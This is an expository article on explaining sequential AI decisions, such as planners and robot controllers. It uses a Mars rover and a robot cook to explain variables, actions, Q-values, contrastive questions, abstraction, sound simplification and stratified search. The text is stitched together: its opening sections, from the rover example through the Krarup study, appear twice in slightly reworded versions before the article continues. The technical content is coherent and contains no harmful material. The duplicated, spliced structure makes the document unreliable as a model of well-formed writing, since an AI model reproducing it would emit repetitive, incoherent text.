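# Explaining an AI system's decisions through key variables and key actions, at a level of detail that suits the user

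## Decisions, variables and actions, and the ways to simplify them

Many AI systems, such as delivery planners and robot controllers, make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Explaining such a system means giving a person a true account of why it acted as it did, in a form they can use. This is difficult mostly because the system may track thousands of facts and take thousands of steps, while a person can keep perhaps a handful in mind at once. Any explanation a person can follow therefore omits most of the process, and the hard part is choosing what to omit.

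Wallis and Shortliffe's chapter on programs that advise doctors, *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, listed four uses for an explanation: it lets the builders find errors in the program's reasoning, assures users that the reasoning is logical, may persuade them that surprising advice is sound, and teaches them things they didn't know. The right amount of detail depends on the use. An engineer looking for a fault may want every rule the program applied, while a doctor deciding whether to accept a surprising diagnosis probably wants two or three facts.

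### A rover that drives the wrong way

*Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) adapts an example from a standard test problem for planning programs that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A rover on Mars is at a location called w0 and has to sample a rock at w1. Someone watching would expect it to drive to w1 and take the sample. Instead, it drives back to its base (the lander), performs a reset that recharges its batteries, drives to w1 and then samples the rock. The rover recharges first because sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and its level is too low.

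A *variable* is a feature of the situation that can change. Here the variables are all yes-or-no questions: is the rover at w1, is its sample store empty, is the battery above 75%? Planning papers use the term "fluent" or "proposition", and machine learning papers usually use "feature". A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, so it includes the value of every variable.

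An *action* is one thing the rover can do in a state. In a planning program each action comes with a list of conditions and a list of effects. To sample the rock, the rover must be at w1 with an empty store and a battery above 75%. Afterwards it holds a rock sample and the store is full, and two variables have switched from true to false: the store is no longer empty, and the battery is no longer above 75%. If we write a state *s* as the set of variables that are true in it, the state after the action is

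(*s* ∪ *add*) \ *del*

where *add* is the set of variables that the action makes true and *del* the set that it makes false. That's all the machinery there is. It already implies something that a casual observer might not guess, namely that a second rock would mean another recharge.

A *task model* consists of the variables, the actions with their conditions and effects, the starting state and the goal. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions meant to lead from the start to the goal. The rover's detour is a plan of four actions. The observer's two-action plan fails at the second action because the battery condition is false when the rover reaches the rock. A *policy* is more general than a plan because it is a rule that specifies which action the system takes in each state, including unintended ones. It therefore still applies if a wheel slips and the rover ends up somewhere else.

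The *value of an action*, or Q-value, is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. It is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives this standard definition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rock sample earns 100 points, each drive loses 10 and a recharge loses 5. Going to the lander first takes two drives and one recharge, so its value is 100 − 20 − 5 = 75. If the rover drives straight to the rock, that drive is wasted, and the policy then sends it to the lander and back. That takes three drives and one recharge, so the value is 100 − 30 − 5 = 65.

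### Why a complete account fails

A planning problem with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2 to the power *n* states (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*). Thirty variables, not many for a real robot, give 1,073,741,824 states. A policy written as a table would have a row for each state, and someone reading one row per second without a break would take about 34 years to finish it.

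Some combinations cannot occur. A battery above 75% is also above 50% and above 25%, so three variables for those thresholds have four possible combinations instead of eight. This lowers the total, but each additional independent variable still doubles it.

A plan is much shorter than a policy because it lists only the actions the system is meant to take. It can still be too long, as some plans have hundreds or thousands of steps. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014), which studies plans whose length grows exponentially with problem size, calls such a plan almost impossible for an engineer to analyse. A short plan may also explain nothing. For example, the rover's four-action plan fits on one line but doesn't mention the battery.

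The other obvious idea is to print the reasoning itself. An early example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections by chaining together if-then rules supplied by experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply, the three facts already established, the one still needed, and the conclusion that would follow with a certainty of 0.8. Typing WHY again shows the goal one level up, and typing HOW shows the evidence for a particular fact.

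Each of those answers is readable, but a whole chain of them can be hard to follow. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that people can't follow the trace when the rules are large and full of distracting detail. NEOMYCIN, MYCIN's successor in the 1980s, explained its problem-solving strategy as well as its rules, and *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) judges that even these explanations might burden users with surplus detail. Long traces don't fully explain why the early expert systems failed to catch on, though. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, attributes the failure to expert users not understanding the reasoning, but for MYCIN it also lists the lack of computer terminals in clinics and a consultation that took 20 minutes.

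### A sequence is harder to explain than a single decision

Much of modern explainable AI developed around classifiers, which make one decision and stop. A common method is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it influenced the output and highlights the inputs with the highest scores. One can apply the same method to a policy. For the rover, it would presumably highlight the low battery reading as the main influence on the choice to head for the lander.

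That's correct, but it leaves out the purpose of the trip. Baier, Keane and colleagues make the general objection in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) that attribution may show which features led to an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the system will handle what happens next. Someone watching the rover needs to know that the reset at the lander will raise the battery level and that sampling, two actions later, requires the higher level. Planning researchers call this connection a causal link, meaning that one action makes a variable true and a later action has that variable among its conditions. Here the single link from the reset to the sampling provides most of the explanation, and highlighting features of the first state would not reveal it.

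The system decides and acts at different times, which complicates the explanation further. In between, something may happen that the task model doesn't cover, and the system may switch to another plan. The explanation then has to include the switch as well.

At the other extreme, an explanation can describe the whole policy. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 research seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues criticize both approaches. They say that explanations of isolated actions miss the complexity of the sequence, and that summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence or a particular action. This is a sensible way to divide the methods, but users' questions don't fit the categories as neatly. For example, "Why did it go to the lander?" sounds like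 a question about one action, but its answer lies in the sequence.

### Removing and grouping

*Abstraction* means replacing a system's description with a simpler one that leaves out or merges some of its distinctions. The two basic ways to do it are removal and grouping. Saribatur and colleagues compare removal to the way people forget a detail, and grouping, which they call "clustering", to the way people chunk several details into one. Their example is a set of rules for deciding whether a flower has a scent. Every flower in the example has spiky leaves, so they remove that condition because it never makes a difference. Living in water and living in mud both imply that the flower needs water, so they merge the two into "water or mud" and keep sand separate.

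Both operations work on variables and on actions, which gives four kinds of simplification. For the rover they might look like this:

| | Removal | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| **Variables** | Say nothing about whether the solar panels are active | Treat every battery reading above 75% as "enough charge to sample" |
| **Actions** | Leave out the drives: "It recharged at the lander and sampled the rock" | Call the drive to the lander and the reset "recharging", and the other two actions "collecting the rock" |

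Removing a variable from a task model means deleting it from the conditions and effects of every action, from the starting state and from the goal. States that differed only in that variable then become the same state, so removing each yes-or-no variable halves the number of states, and going from 30 such variables to 10 leaves 1,024. If an action has random outcomes, some of those can merge too. Sreedharan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot cook whose mixing action produces plain batter with probability 1/2, batter with bubbles with probability 1/4, and no batter with probability 1/4. Removing the variable for bubbles merges the first two outcomes into batter with probability 3/4.

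When we remove a variable this way, every plan that worked in the full model still works in the simpler one, since deleting conditions can't make an action harder to perform. But plans that used to fail may now seem to work. If we remove the 75% battery variable, the model lets the rover drive straight to the rock, and the detour looks like a mistake. If we remove the solar panel variable instead, the detour makes as much sense as before. So a variable's importance depends on the question the user asks.

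Grouping loses less detail, because it can keep the one distinction that matters and merge the others. The rover's battery variable is already a grouping, because whoever wrote the task model divided a continuous charge level at a few thresholds. Any explanation built on a task model inherits such choices, good or bad.

When we simplify actions, we usually shorten the account of the plan and leave the plan itself unchanged. A listener who hears that the rover recharged at the lander and then sampled a rock somewhere else can infer that it drove in between, so the account can omit the drive, even though the rover couldn't execute the plan without it. If the account mentions the trip to the lander but omits the recharge, the trip seems to have no purpose.

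Grouping actions has a long history in planning. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) mentions macro operators, which bundle a sequence of steps into a single action, and task hierarchies, in which a high-level task stands for the smaller tasks below it. Most of that work aimed to find plans faster, so a bundle that helps a search program may not mean anything to a person. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* suggests a better approach for explanation, replacing the actions with a description of their purpose, such as "recharging" instead of "drive, then reset".

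### Decomposition comes first

*Decomposition* means splitting a decision, a value or a course of action into parts that can be explained separately. This has to happen before an explanation can leave any part out. The rover's two options had values of 75 and 65. Split by source, the first value is 100 for the rock, −20 for driving and −5 for recharging, and the second is 100, −30 and −5. The rock and recharging contribute the same amount to both values, so the explanation can omit them. The options differ only in driving, because going straight to the rock takes one more trip.

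At this stage the description is longer, with six numbers instead of two, and the gain comes only from the selection that follows. The answer in terms of value ("one more trip") and the answer in terms of variables ("the battery is too low to sample") are different but both correct, and most people would need the second to make sense of the first.

A course of action can be split in a similar way. Sreedharan and colleagues' robot cook can't bake a cake, and the full reason involves a model of every movement its arm could make. But baking a cake includes making batter, the mixing action requires a whisk, and there is no whisk. The explanation can leave out the rest of the recipe, because if a necessary part is impossible, so is the whole. Some learning systems already divide their actions into subtasks. Saulières describes hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy picks the next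 subtask and a low-level policy carries it out. Researchers developed these for performance, not explanation, so the subtasks don't always have names that a person would recognise.

### Do people explain plans this way?

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 people recruited online. Everyone saw four planning problems, each with its best plan. The researchers then added a constraint that made the plan worse or ruled out any plan, and asked the person to explain why. In one problem, a rover could send data only from a spot where the lander was visible, and 13 of the 20 people gave that restriction as a reason why one of the paths made the mission impossible.

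The 160 explanations were 7 to 88 words long. Of these, 151 (94%) corresponded to an abstraction, meaning that the person had named some condition or duration that the researchers could delete from the problem. I would treat that percentage with caution because the coding was generous.

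## Decisions, variables and actions, and the ways to simplify them

Many AI systems, such as delivery planners and robot controllers, make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Explaining such a system means giving a person a true account of why it did what it did, in a form the person can use. This is difficult mostly because the system may track thousands of facts and take thousands of steps, while a person can keep perhaps a handful in mind at once. The hard part is choosing what to leave out, since any explanation a person can follow omits most of the process.

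In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a chapter on programs that advise doctors, Wallis and Shortliffe listed four uses for explanations. An explanation lets the builders find errors in the program's reasoning, assures users that the reasoning is logical, may persuade them that surprising advice is sound, and teaches them something new. Different uses can call for different levels of detail. An engineer looking for a fault may want every rule the program applied, whereas a doctor deciding whether to accept an odd diagnosis probably wants two or three facts.

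### A rover that drives the wrong way

A small example can introduce most of the vocabulary. It comes from *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021), which adapted it from a standard test problem for planning programs. A rover on Mars is at a place called w0 and has to sample a rock at w1. An observer would expect it to drive to w1 and take the sample. Instead it drives back to its base (the lander), performs a reset that recharges its batteries, drives to w1, and then samples the rock. It does this because sampling requires a battery level above 75%, which the rover doesn't have at first.

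A *variable* is one feature of the situation that can change. Here the variables are all yes-or-no: is the rover at w1, is its sample store empty, is the battery above 75%? Planning researchers call a variable a "fluent" or "proposition", and machine learning researchers usually call it a "feature". A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, so it includes the value of every variable.

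An *action* is one thing the rover can do in a state. In a planning program each action comes with a list of conditions and a list of effects. To sample the rock, the rover must be at w1 with an empty store and a battery above 75%. Afterwards it holds a rock sample and the store is full, and two variables have switched from true to false: the store is no longer empty, and the battery is no longer above 75%. If *s* is the set of variables that are true before the action, the state after it is

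(*s* ∪ *add*) \ *del*

where *add* is the set of variables that the action makes true and *del* the set that it makes false. That's all the machinery there is. It already implies something that a casual observer might not guess, namely that a second rock would mean another recharge.

A *task model* consists of the variables, the actions with their conditions and effects, the starting state and the goal. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions meant to lead from the start to the goal. The rover's detour is a plan of four actions. The two-action plan the observer had in mind fails at its second action because the battery condition is false when the rover reaches the rock. A *policy* is more general than a plan because it specifies an action for each state, including states the system was never meant to reach. It therefore still applies when a wheel slips and the rover ends up somewhere else.

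The last term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The *value of an action*, or Q-value, is the total reward that the system can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives this standard definition. Suppose that a rock sample earns 100 points, each drive subtracts 10 and a recharge subtracts 5. Going to the lander first takes two drives and one recharge, so its value is 100 − 20 − 5 = 75. Driving straight to the rock wastes a drive, but the rover then follows its policy and drives to the lander and back to the rock. That makes three drives and one recharge, so the action still has a value of 100 − 30 − 5 = 65.

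### Why a complete account fails

A planning problem with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2 to the power *n* states (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*). Thirty variables, which is not many for a real robot, give 1,073,741,824 states, and a policy written as a table would have a row for each. Reading one row per second without a break would take about 34 years.

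Not every combination can occur. A battery above 75% is also above 50% and 25%, so three variables for those thresholds have four possible combinations instead of eight. But each additional independent variable still doubles the total.

A plan is much shorter than a policy because it lists only the actions the system intends to take. But for some planning problems, the length of the plan grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and according to *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014), an engineer would find such a plan almost impossible to analyse. A short plan may also explain nothing. For example, the rover's four-action plan fits on one line but doesn't include the battery.

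The other obvious idea is to print the reasoning itself. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, chained together if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply, the three facts it has established, the one it still lacks, and the conclusion that would follow with a certainty of 0.8. Typing WHY again shows the goal one level higher, and HOW shows the evidence for a particular fact.

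Each of those answers is readable, but a whole chain of them can be hard to follow. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that people struggle to follow the trace when the rules are large and full of distracting detail. NEOMYCIN, MYCIN's successor in the 1980s, explained its problem-solving strategy as well as its rules, and even these explanations might burden users with surplus detail, according to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020). Long traces don't fully explain why the early expert systems failed to catch on, though. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that they failed because expert users didn't understand the reasoning, but for MYCIN it also lists the lack of computer terminals in clinics and a consultation that took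 20 minutes.

### A sequence is harder to explain than a single decision

Much of modern explainable AI developed around classifiers, which make a single decision. A common method is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it influenced the output and highlights the inputs with the highest scores. Researchers have also applied this method to policies. For the rover, it would presumably highlight the low battery reading as the input that drove the choice to head for the lander.

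That explanation is correct, but it leaves out the purpose of the trip. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that attribution may show which features led to an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the system expects to handle the consequences. The rover's observer needs to know that the reset at the lander will raise the battery level and that sampling, two actions later, requires the higher level. Planning researchers call this connection a causal link: one action makes a variable true, and a later action requires it to be true. Here a single causal link, from the reset to the sampling, provides most of the explanation, and highlighting variables in the first state would not reveal it.

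The delay between deciding and acting also complicates explanation. During that delay, something may happen that the task model doesn't cover, and the system may switch to another plan. The explanation then has to include the switch as well.

In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 research seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that explanations of isolated actions miss the complexity of the sequence, while summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence or a particular action. This is a sensible way to divide the methods, but users' questions don't fit these categories as neatly. For example, "Why did it go to the lander?" sounds like a question about one action, but the answer depends on the sequence.

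### Removing and grouping

*Abstraction* means replacing a system's description with a simpler one that leaves out or merges some of its distinctions. The two basic methods are removing details and grouping them. Saribatur and colleagues liken removal to the way people forget a detail, and grouping, which they call "clustering", to the way people chunk several details into one. Their example is a set of rules that decide whether a flower has a scent. Every flower in the example has spiky leaves, so they remove that condition because it never makes a difference. Living in water and living in mud both imply that the flower needs water, so they merge them into "water or mud" and keep sand separate.

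Both operations work on variables and on actions, which gives four kinds of simplification. For the rover they might look like this:

| | Removal | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Say nothing about whether the solar panels are active | Treat every battery reading above 75% as "enough charge to sample" |
| Actions | Leave out the drives: "It recharged at the lander and sampled the rock" | Call the drive to the lander and the reset "recharging", and the other two actions "collecting the rock" |

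To remove a variable from a task model, one deletes it from the conditions and effects of every action, from the starting state and from the goal. States that differed only in that variable then become the same state, so each removal halves the number of states, and going from 30 variables to 10 leaves 1,024. When an action has random outcomes, some of those merge too. In their 2025 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot cook whose mixing action gives plain batter with probability 1/2, batter with bubbles with probability 1/4, and no batter with probability 1/4. Without the variable for bubbles, the first two outcomes become a single outcome, batter, with probability 3/4.

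Every plan that worked in the full model still works after a variable is deleted, because no action has that variable among its conditions any more, but plans that used to fail may now seem to work. Without the 75% battery variable, nothing in the model stops the rover from driving straight to the rock, so the detour looks like a mistake. If we delete the solar panels instead, the detour makes as much sense as before. A variable's importance therefore depends on the question being asked, and the battery matters when the question is about this detour.

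Grouping loses less information, because it can keep the one distinction that matters and drop the others. The rover's battery variable is already a grouping, because whoever wrote the task model reduced a continuous charge level to a few thresholds. Any explanation built on a task model inherits such choices, good or bad.

Simplifying actions usually shortens the explanation but leaves the plan unchanged. A listener who hears that the rover recharged at the lander and then sampled a rock somewhere else can infer that it drove in between, so the explanation can omit the drive even though the rover's plan must include it. If the explanation left out the recharge instead, the rover would seem to have visited the lander for no reason.

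Planning researchers have long grouped actions. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) mentions macro operators, which bundle a sequence of steps into a single action, and task hierarchies, in which a high-level task stands for the smaller tasks below it. Hierarchical planning has mainly aimed at finding plans faster, so a bundle that helps a search program may not mean anything to a person. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* suggests an approach better suited to explanation, replacing the actions with abstract descriptions of their purpose, such as "recharging" instead of "drive, then reset".

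### Decomposition comes first

*Decomposition* means splitting a decision, a value or a course of action into parts that one can explain separately. An explanation can then leave out the parts that don't matter to the user. For example, the rover's two options had values of 75 and 65. Split by source, the first value is 100 for the rock, −20 for driving and −5 for recharging, and the second is 100, −30 and −5. The explanation can omit the rock and the recharging because they are the same for both options. It only needs to mention the driving, since going straight to the rock takes one more trip.

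The split lengthened the description from two numbers to six, and the gain came only from the selection afterwards. The resulting answer, "one more trip", is correct but incomplete, because a person probably has to hear that the battery is too low for sampling before the extra trip makes sense.

A course of action can be split into subtasks in a similar way. In Sreedharan and colleagues' 2025 paper, a robot cook can't bake a cake because making the batter requires mixing, mixing requires a whisk, and there is no whisk. The robot's full task model also includes constraints on how it can move, but the explanation can leave out these and the rest of the recipe, because one impossible necessary step makes the whole task impossible. Some learning systems already divide tasks into subtasks. Saulières describes hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy picks the next subtask and a low-level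 policy carries it out. Researchers developed these for performance, not explanation, so a person may not recognise the subtasks.

### How people explain plans

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, studied whether people simplify like this without being told to. They gave 20 participants four planning problems, each with its best plan. Then they added a constraint that made the plan worse or ruled out any plan, and asked the participants to explain why. In one problem, a rover could send data only from a spot where the lander was visible. Thirteen of the 20 participants cited that restriction to explain why one of the paths made the mission impossible.

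The 160 explanations ran from 7 to 88 words, and 151 of them (94%) corresponded to an abstraction, meaning that the participant had named a condition, duration or other feature that the researchers could delete from the problem. That percentage deserves some caution because the coding was generous. Even an answer that only described the longer plan ("it has to drive three times") counted, because the driving time could be deleted. The researchers expected one abstraction per explanation, but 71 of the 151 contained exactly one, 43 contained two, and the rest contained three or more.

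The explanations contained 265 abstractions in total. When the researchers carried out the deletions, 159 closed the gap between the two plans completely, which meant the participant had named a real cause, and 48 made no difference. Several people, for instance, blamed a satellite's slower plan on the time it took to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do that while it was busy with something else. Deleting the calibration time and planning again leaves the gap unchanged, which shows that this explanation is wrong.

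## Fixing the question and what the simplification must keep true

A variable's importance depends on the question, so the first step in building an explanation is to write the question down in full. People usually state only half of it.

### The half that people leave out

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, concludes that people want to know why something happened rather than something else they had expected. The event that happened is the *fact*, P, and the expected alternative is the *foil*, Q. A *contrastive question* has the form "why P and not Q?", but speakers very often leave out Q.

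Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The speaker may wonder why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

Knowing the foil also makes the answer shorter. Suppose a program that sorts pictures of arthropods labels one as a beetle, and a user asks why it isn't a spider. It is enough to answer that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. A full explanation of the beetle label would also need to mention the wings, the eyes and the missing stinger, since bees and flies have six legs too.

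Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that not every why-question has an implied foil. They think people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken chain of causes. Contrastive methods are less useful for such questions because they leave out everything that doesn't affect the comparison.

When the speaker gives no foil, someone has to ask for it or guess it, because filling in "rather than not P" would mean listing all the causes of P. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for part of this task. When a parent planning an afternoon types "Do I have the time to buy shoes", a language model turns this into a question that conventional planning software can answer, of the type "can the plan include this goal?", with "shopping" as the goal. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled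 to come up with questions, so the researchers added a component that suggests some.

Questions about plans tend to fall into a few kinds. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) handles eight, including why the plan uses one action instead of another, why it uses an action at all, and why it takes so long. For each kind, Sarwar adds a constraint to the task model that forces any new plan to do what the user suggested, then plans again and compares the results. If the planner finds no new plan, either none exists or the planner failed to find it. For the systems Sarwar studies, which mix discrete actions with continuous change, no algorithm can determine which is true in every case.

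A few questions only look like "why P and not Q?". "Why did the rover go to the lander today but not yesterday?" compares two things that both happened, so *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) defines it separately. "What would have to be different for the rover to drive straight to the rock?" asks for a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the inputs that would change the outcome. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones, which explain the difference between two outcomes.

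### From a question to a bound

In Sreedharan and colleagues' 2025 paper, a user asks a robot cook, "Why can't you bake the cake?" The user is implicitly asking why the robot says that nothing will work instead of following a policy that would, so the unstated foil is every policy open to the robot. The paper writes a query as a pair ⟨π, Π′⟩, where π is the policy the system chose and Π′ is the set of policies the user might have expected. For the cake, π is empty because the robot has no policy to offer, and Π′ contains every policy open to it.

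The next step is to turn the query into an *explanatory criterion*. This is a bound on cost or on the probability of reaching the goal, which a foil would have to break in order to be the better choice. There are three kinds:

- No policy reaches the goal at all. This is the criterion for the cake.
- No policy reaches the goal with a probability above *X*.
- No policy has an expected cost below *X*, where cost may be time, money or anything else that adds up.

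Sometimes the user supplies *X*, as in "Why does this take more than an hour?" If the user proposes an alternative instead, *X* is the cost or the success probability of the system's own policy, and the claim is that the alternative does no better. A question about one specific alternative can be handled by building a version of the model that allows only that alternative. For the rover, this version would allow only driving to w1 and sampling, and the criterion would be that this plan never reaches the goal. The framework uses a criterion about probability rather than cost wherever one is sufficient, because these systems put reaching the goal first and use cost to choose among policies that are equally likely to reach it.

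The paper says that these criteria cover every contrastive question the system can answer. This is true only because the system compares policies on just cost and probability of success. Someone who asks why the robot used the expensive butter will get an answer only if the cost includes the price of butter.

### Simplifying in the safe direction

The robot's full task model covers every movement of the arm and every way a step can go wrong, so studying it to check the criterion is now possible in principle but impractical for the user. Sreedharan and colleagues write Comp_H(*M*, κ) for the time a person needs to establish whether criterion κ holds in model *M*, and set it to infinity if the person can't do so. The aim is to transform *M*, step by step, into a model that minimizes this time.

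The robot can't bake the cake even if we ignore all limits on how its arm can move. It still can't if we also ignore chance, so that nothing slips and mixing always succeeds. We can then simplify the goal from a cake to batter, which every successful run would need at some point, and the robot can't make that either. Very little of the model is now left beyond the mixing action and the missing whisk.

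The argument works because every step made the task easier. If a robot that can reach anywhere and never slips can't even make batter, then the real robot can't bake a cake. The paper captures this in a condition called *soundness*. A transformation *T* is sound for κ if

κ holds in *T*(*M*) ⇒ κ holds in *M*.

The implication runs from the simple model to the original, and it need not run back. (The paper's informal overview puts it the other way round, as a ban on violating criteria that were true before. The formal definition is the one that the proofs rely on.) For each of the transformations it uses, the paper shows that

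lowest cost in *T*(*M*) ≤ lowest cost in *M*

highest probability of success in *T*(*M*) ≥ highest probability of success in *M*

so any limit that appears in the simple model is also a limit on the original.

Deleting the whisk variable shows why the direction matters. As with the rover's battery, a plan that used to fail now seems to work, and the simplified robot bakes its cake. A criterion that was true in the full model is now false. This violates the informal wording, but the transformation is still sound by the formal definition. It is useless here because the simplified model no longer explains the failure. The method therefore has to check separately that the criterion still holds after each simplification, which it does by solving the simplified planning problem.

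The paper requires soundness for every criterion, not only the one in question, so that the simplified model never shows a limit that the full model lacks. It can still show abilities that the robot lacks. A user who hears the explanation and buys a whisk may expect batter every time, although mixing fails one time in four in the full model. To prevent this, the paper relies heavily on telling the user that the model is a simplification and, when possible, exactly how it differs from the original.

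The paper groups the transformations into four classes:

| Class | What it does | For the robot cook |
|---|---|---|
| State abstraction | Deletes variables and merges the states that differed only in them | Ignore the limits on how the arm can move |
| Determinization | Replaces a random action with one action per outcome and lets the planner choose | Mixing always gives batter, with or without bubbles |
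| Decomposition | Replaces the goal with a subgoal that every successful run must reach | Make batter instead of a cake |
| Local approximation | Keeps only the states and actions that matter for the question | Leave out the industrial mixer, which works only in a cake factory |

Each class is optimistic, as soundness requires. For example, when state abstraction merges two outcomes of an action, it keeps the lower of their costs. Decomposition is optimistic because reaching a point along the way can't have a higher cost or a lower probability than completing the whole journey.

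Even with a small model, the user may not see why the criterion holds, so the explanation also includes a *witness*, extra information that demonstrates it. In the cake example, the witness is an imagined attempt in which the robot gets as far as mixing and has to stop because there is no whisk. A full proof would also be a witness, but readable proofs are hard to produce. The explanation can also show the user a changed situation in which the criterion fails, such as the same kitchen with a whisk. The final message consists of the criterion (which may be left unstated if it is obvious), the simplified model and the witness.

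### Finding the simplest model that still works

Finding the best simplification by trying every combination of transformations takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and testing each one means solving a planning problem. The paper's *stratified search* reduces this work by choosing the variables first. It starts with only the variables in the goal and adds others back until the criterion holds. It then considers no larger models and, among the models of that size that meet the criterion, keeps the one with the lowest estimated effort. Next it tries determinization, decomposition and local approximation, in that order, and keeps each change only if the criterion still holds. Decomposition comes before local approximation because an easier goal lets local approximation delete more.

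Suppose the cook's model has 30 variables, one of which is the goal, "the cake is baked". In a model with only that variable, baking has no conditions, so the robot can bake the cake. Adding "has batter" doesn't stop it, because mixing then has no conditions. Adding only "has a whisk" doesn't stop it either, because without the batter nothing connects the whisk to the cake. With both, baking requires batter and mixing requires a whisk, so the robot can't bake the cake. The search finds this pair after testing at most 1 + 29 + 406 = 436 models, out of roughly 537 million ways of choosing from the 29 other variables.

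How well this works depends heavily on the problem. On lift-scheduling problems, the search took about 10 seconds and cut the average size of the model from about 75 to 8. On air-travel problems, it took more than three hours on average, which is too slow for conversation.

The last step of the search, local approximation, can delete an action that the explanation needs. It works out which variables could ever become true if luck were always good and no action ever made anything false, then deletes any action that still can't get started. This removes the industrial mixer. Applied literally, it would also remove ordinary mixing, which needs a whisk that nothing in the kitchen supplies. The task would remain impossible with the actions that are left, so the simplification would still meet the criterion, but the user would hear only that the robot has no way to make batter, which is true but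 not much help. The paper's own explanation of the cake keeps the mixing action. The user study used a different rule that works backwards from the goal and deletes only actions that can't contribute to it, which would avoid the problem.

### The same robot with a different question

Suppose the robot now has its whisk, each attempt at mixing takes 10 minutes, and the robot can try again whenever it fails. It estimates that the batter will take 13 minutes. The user knows that mixing takes 10 and asks, "Why is it slow?"

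Mixing succeeds three times out of four, so the robot needs 4/3 attempts on average, or 13 minutes and 20 seconds. The criterion is that no policy has an expected time below 13 minutes, which is true in the full model. If we ignore chance, the planner picks the successful outcome, the batter is ready after 10 minutes and the criterion fails. Ignoring chance did no harm when the question was about the missing whisk, but here it removes the answer, which is that one attempt in four fails. We can still ignore the bubbles, because the probability of getting batter stays at 3/4.

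The number in the question also matters. If the user had asked why the robot can't finish in 8 minutes, one could ignore chance again, since even a lucky attempt takes 10 minutes. But one can't use determinization to answer a question about the probability itself, such as "Why is there only a 75% chance that the first attempt works?", because removing chance makes anything that can succeed do so with probability 1.

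### What the framework takes for granted

All of this needs a task model whose variables and actions a person can read. A neural network that plays a video game doesn't come with one. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say in a footnote that one could always convert an unreadable model into a readable one, citing their earlier work.

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts from a list of concepts that users consider relevant and trains a classifier to detect each one. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a user might ask why the character jumps over a skull instead of walking left. A simulator shows that walking left fails at that spot. To find out why, the method lists every concept that is absent there as a possible missing condition. It then samples nearby states in which walking left works and crosses off any concept that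 is absent from one of them, since the action can succeed without it. The concept "no skull on the left" remains. If no concept remains, the user's list is incomplete.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so the full method assigns each candidate a probability instead of immediately crossing it off. It identified the right condition in every test, though in one case with a probability of only 0.51, because the concept was so common that seeing it whenever the action worked was weak evidence. This is a useful way around the assumption, but "always" seems too strong. The method needs a simulator and a good list of concepts, and it recovers a single condition or a partial account of costs, with a probability attached, whereas the transformations above need a whole task model.

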